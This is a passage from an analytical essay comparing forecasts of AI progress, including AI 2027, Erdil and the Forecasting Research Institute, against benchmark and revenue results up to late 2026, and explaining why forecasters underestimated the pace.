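Comparing 2027 with 2040 or 2050 exaggerates the disagreement. The fairest comparison is between forecasts of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and forecasts of an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert. On that comparison, the AI Futures Project's probabilities are about two to three times Erdil's, even though its deadline is one year earlier. The disagreement is serious, but Erdil still sees a one-in-five chance of something enormous happening within about two years.

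None of these events is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and some depend more than others on the assumptions behind runaway growth. AI could replace the best researchers even if returns to research were low and progress slowed afterwards. For AI to beat top experts at nearly everything only months later, several conditions would have to hold. If AI replaced the best researchers in the middle of 2027 and each new model took three months, there would be time for only two more models before 2028. Each would have to be a very large improvement, unless most of the gains came from changes that take less time than training a model.

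The AI Futures Project does consider scarce inputs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold back progress, before counting any help from AI. An early date therefore depends on AI's help outweighing that slowdown. The November update's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. That estimate is relevant to when AI might replace AI researchers, but much less relevant to other experts' work. Because the forecast moved so far on this one estimate, it is no more reliable than the estimate.

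Erdil's later median would make sense if returns were lower, chips scarcer or broad skills slower to arrive. The published figures do not distinguish between these possibilities. "Full automation" also sounds broader than expert performance, because it leaves no work for people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's event requires the broadest capability, because a single occupation in which AI fell short would delay it. Suppose there are 20 groups of occupations, and AI has a 90 percent chance of reaching the required standard in each by some date. The chance that it reaches the standard in all 20 by then is 90 percent if one underlying capability decides every case, but 12 percent if the cases are independent. Two forecasters could therefore agree about each occupation and still give very different dates if only one of them treats capability as a single quantity. The panel answered before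 the autumn's mathematical results, so its members may have changed their minds since.

### A good record on benchmarks and revenue

Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months' time tended to take six to 18 months.

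Todd's own forecasts, some of them made for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, were more bullish than most.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
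| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

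These are large errors, and they are strong evidence against the view that AI progress is mostly hype. But even steady progress can produce errors of this kind. Todd realized that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. If the odds double every quarter, a model that starts at 2 percent reaches about 4 percent after one quarter and 91 percent after nine. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would have expected 19 percent. That forecast would be far too low, even though progress had not accelerated on a scale like the ECI.

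Todd's other explanation is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so these forecasts would have been too low even without further acceleration, to which Todd also gave too little weight. The misses are not independent, because one unexpected advance in reasoning or agents can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

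Revenue measures usefulness more directly, because customers have to find the models worth paying for. It still cannot show that progress is self-sustaining, because it also paid for more chips and staff. Some revenue forecasts were too low, but Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

*AI 2027*, which predicts runaway progress, has one of the better records. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026. Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90 percent. The result depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging them individually gave 75 percent, while grouping them by category first gave between 58 and 66 percent. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that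 the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

So far, however, these grades cover only the part of the scenario before the explosion. The scenario places the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 percent of the original pace, this rise would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. A scenario can get the earlier part right, since that depends mostly on existing trends, and still be wrong about the explosion, which depends on feedback that nobody has yet observed at full strength.

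Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by the autumn of 2026. The lack of a large effect could mean that narrow capability has advanced faster than broad capability, or that businesses have been slow to adopt systems that are already capable. Epoch AI's test supports the first explanation for the kind of work it covered, because the models failed even when an organisation had prepared the accounts, files and instructions they needed.
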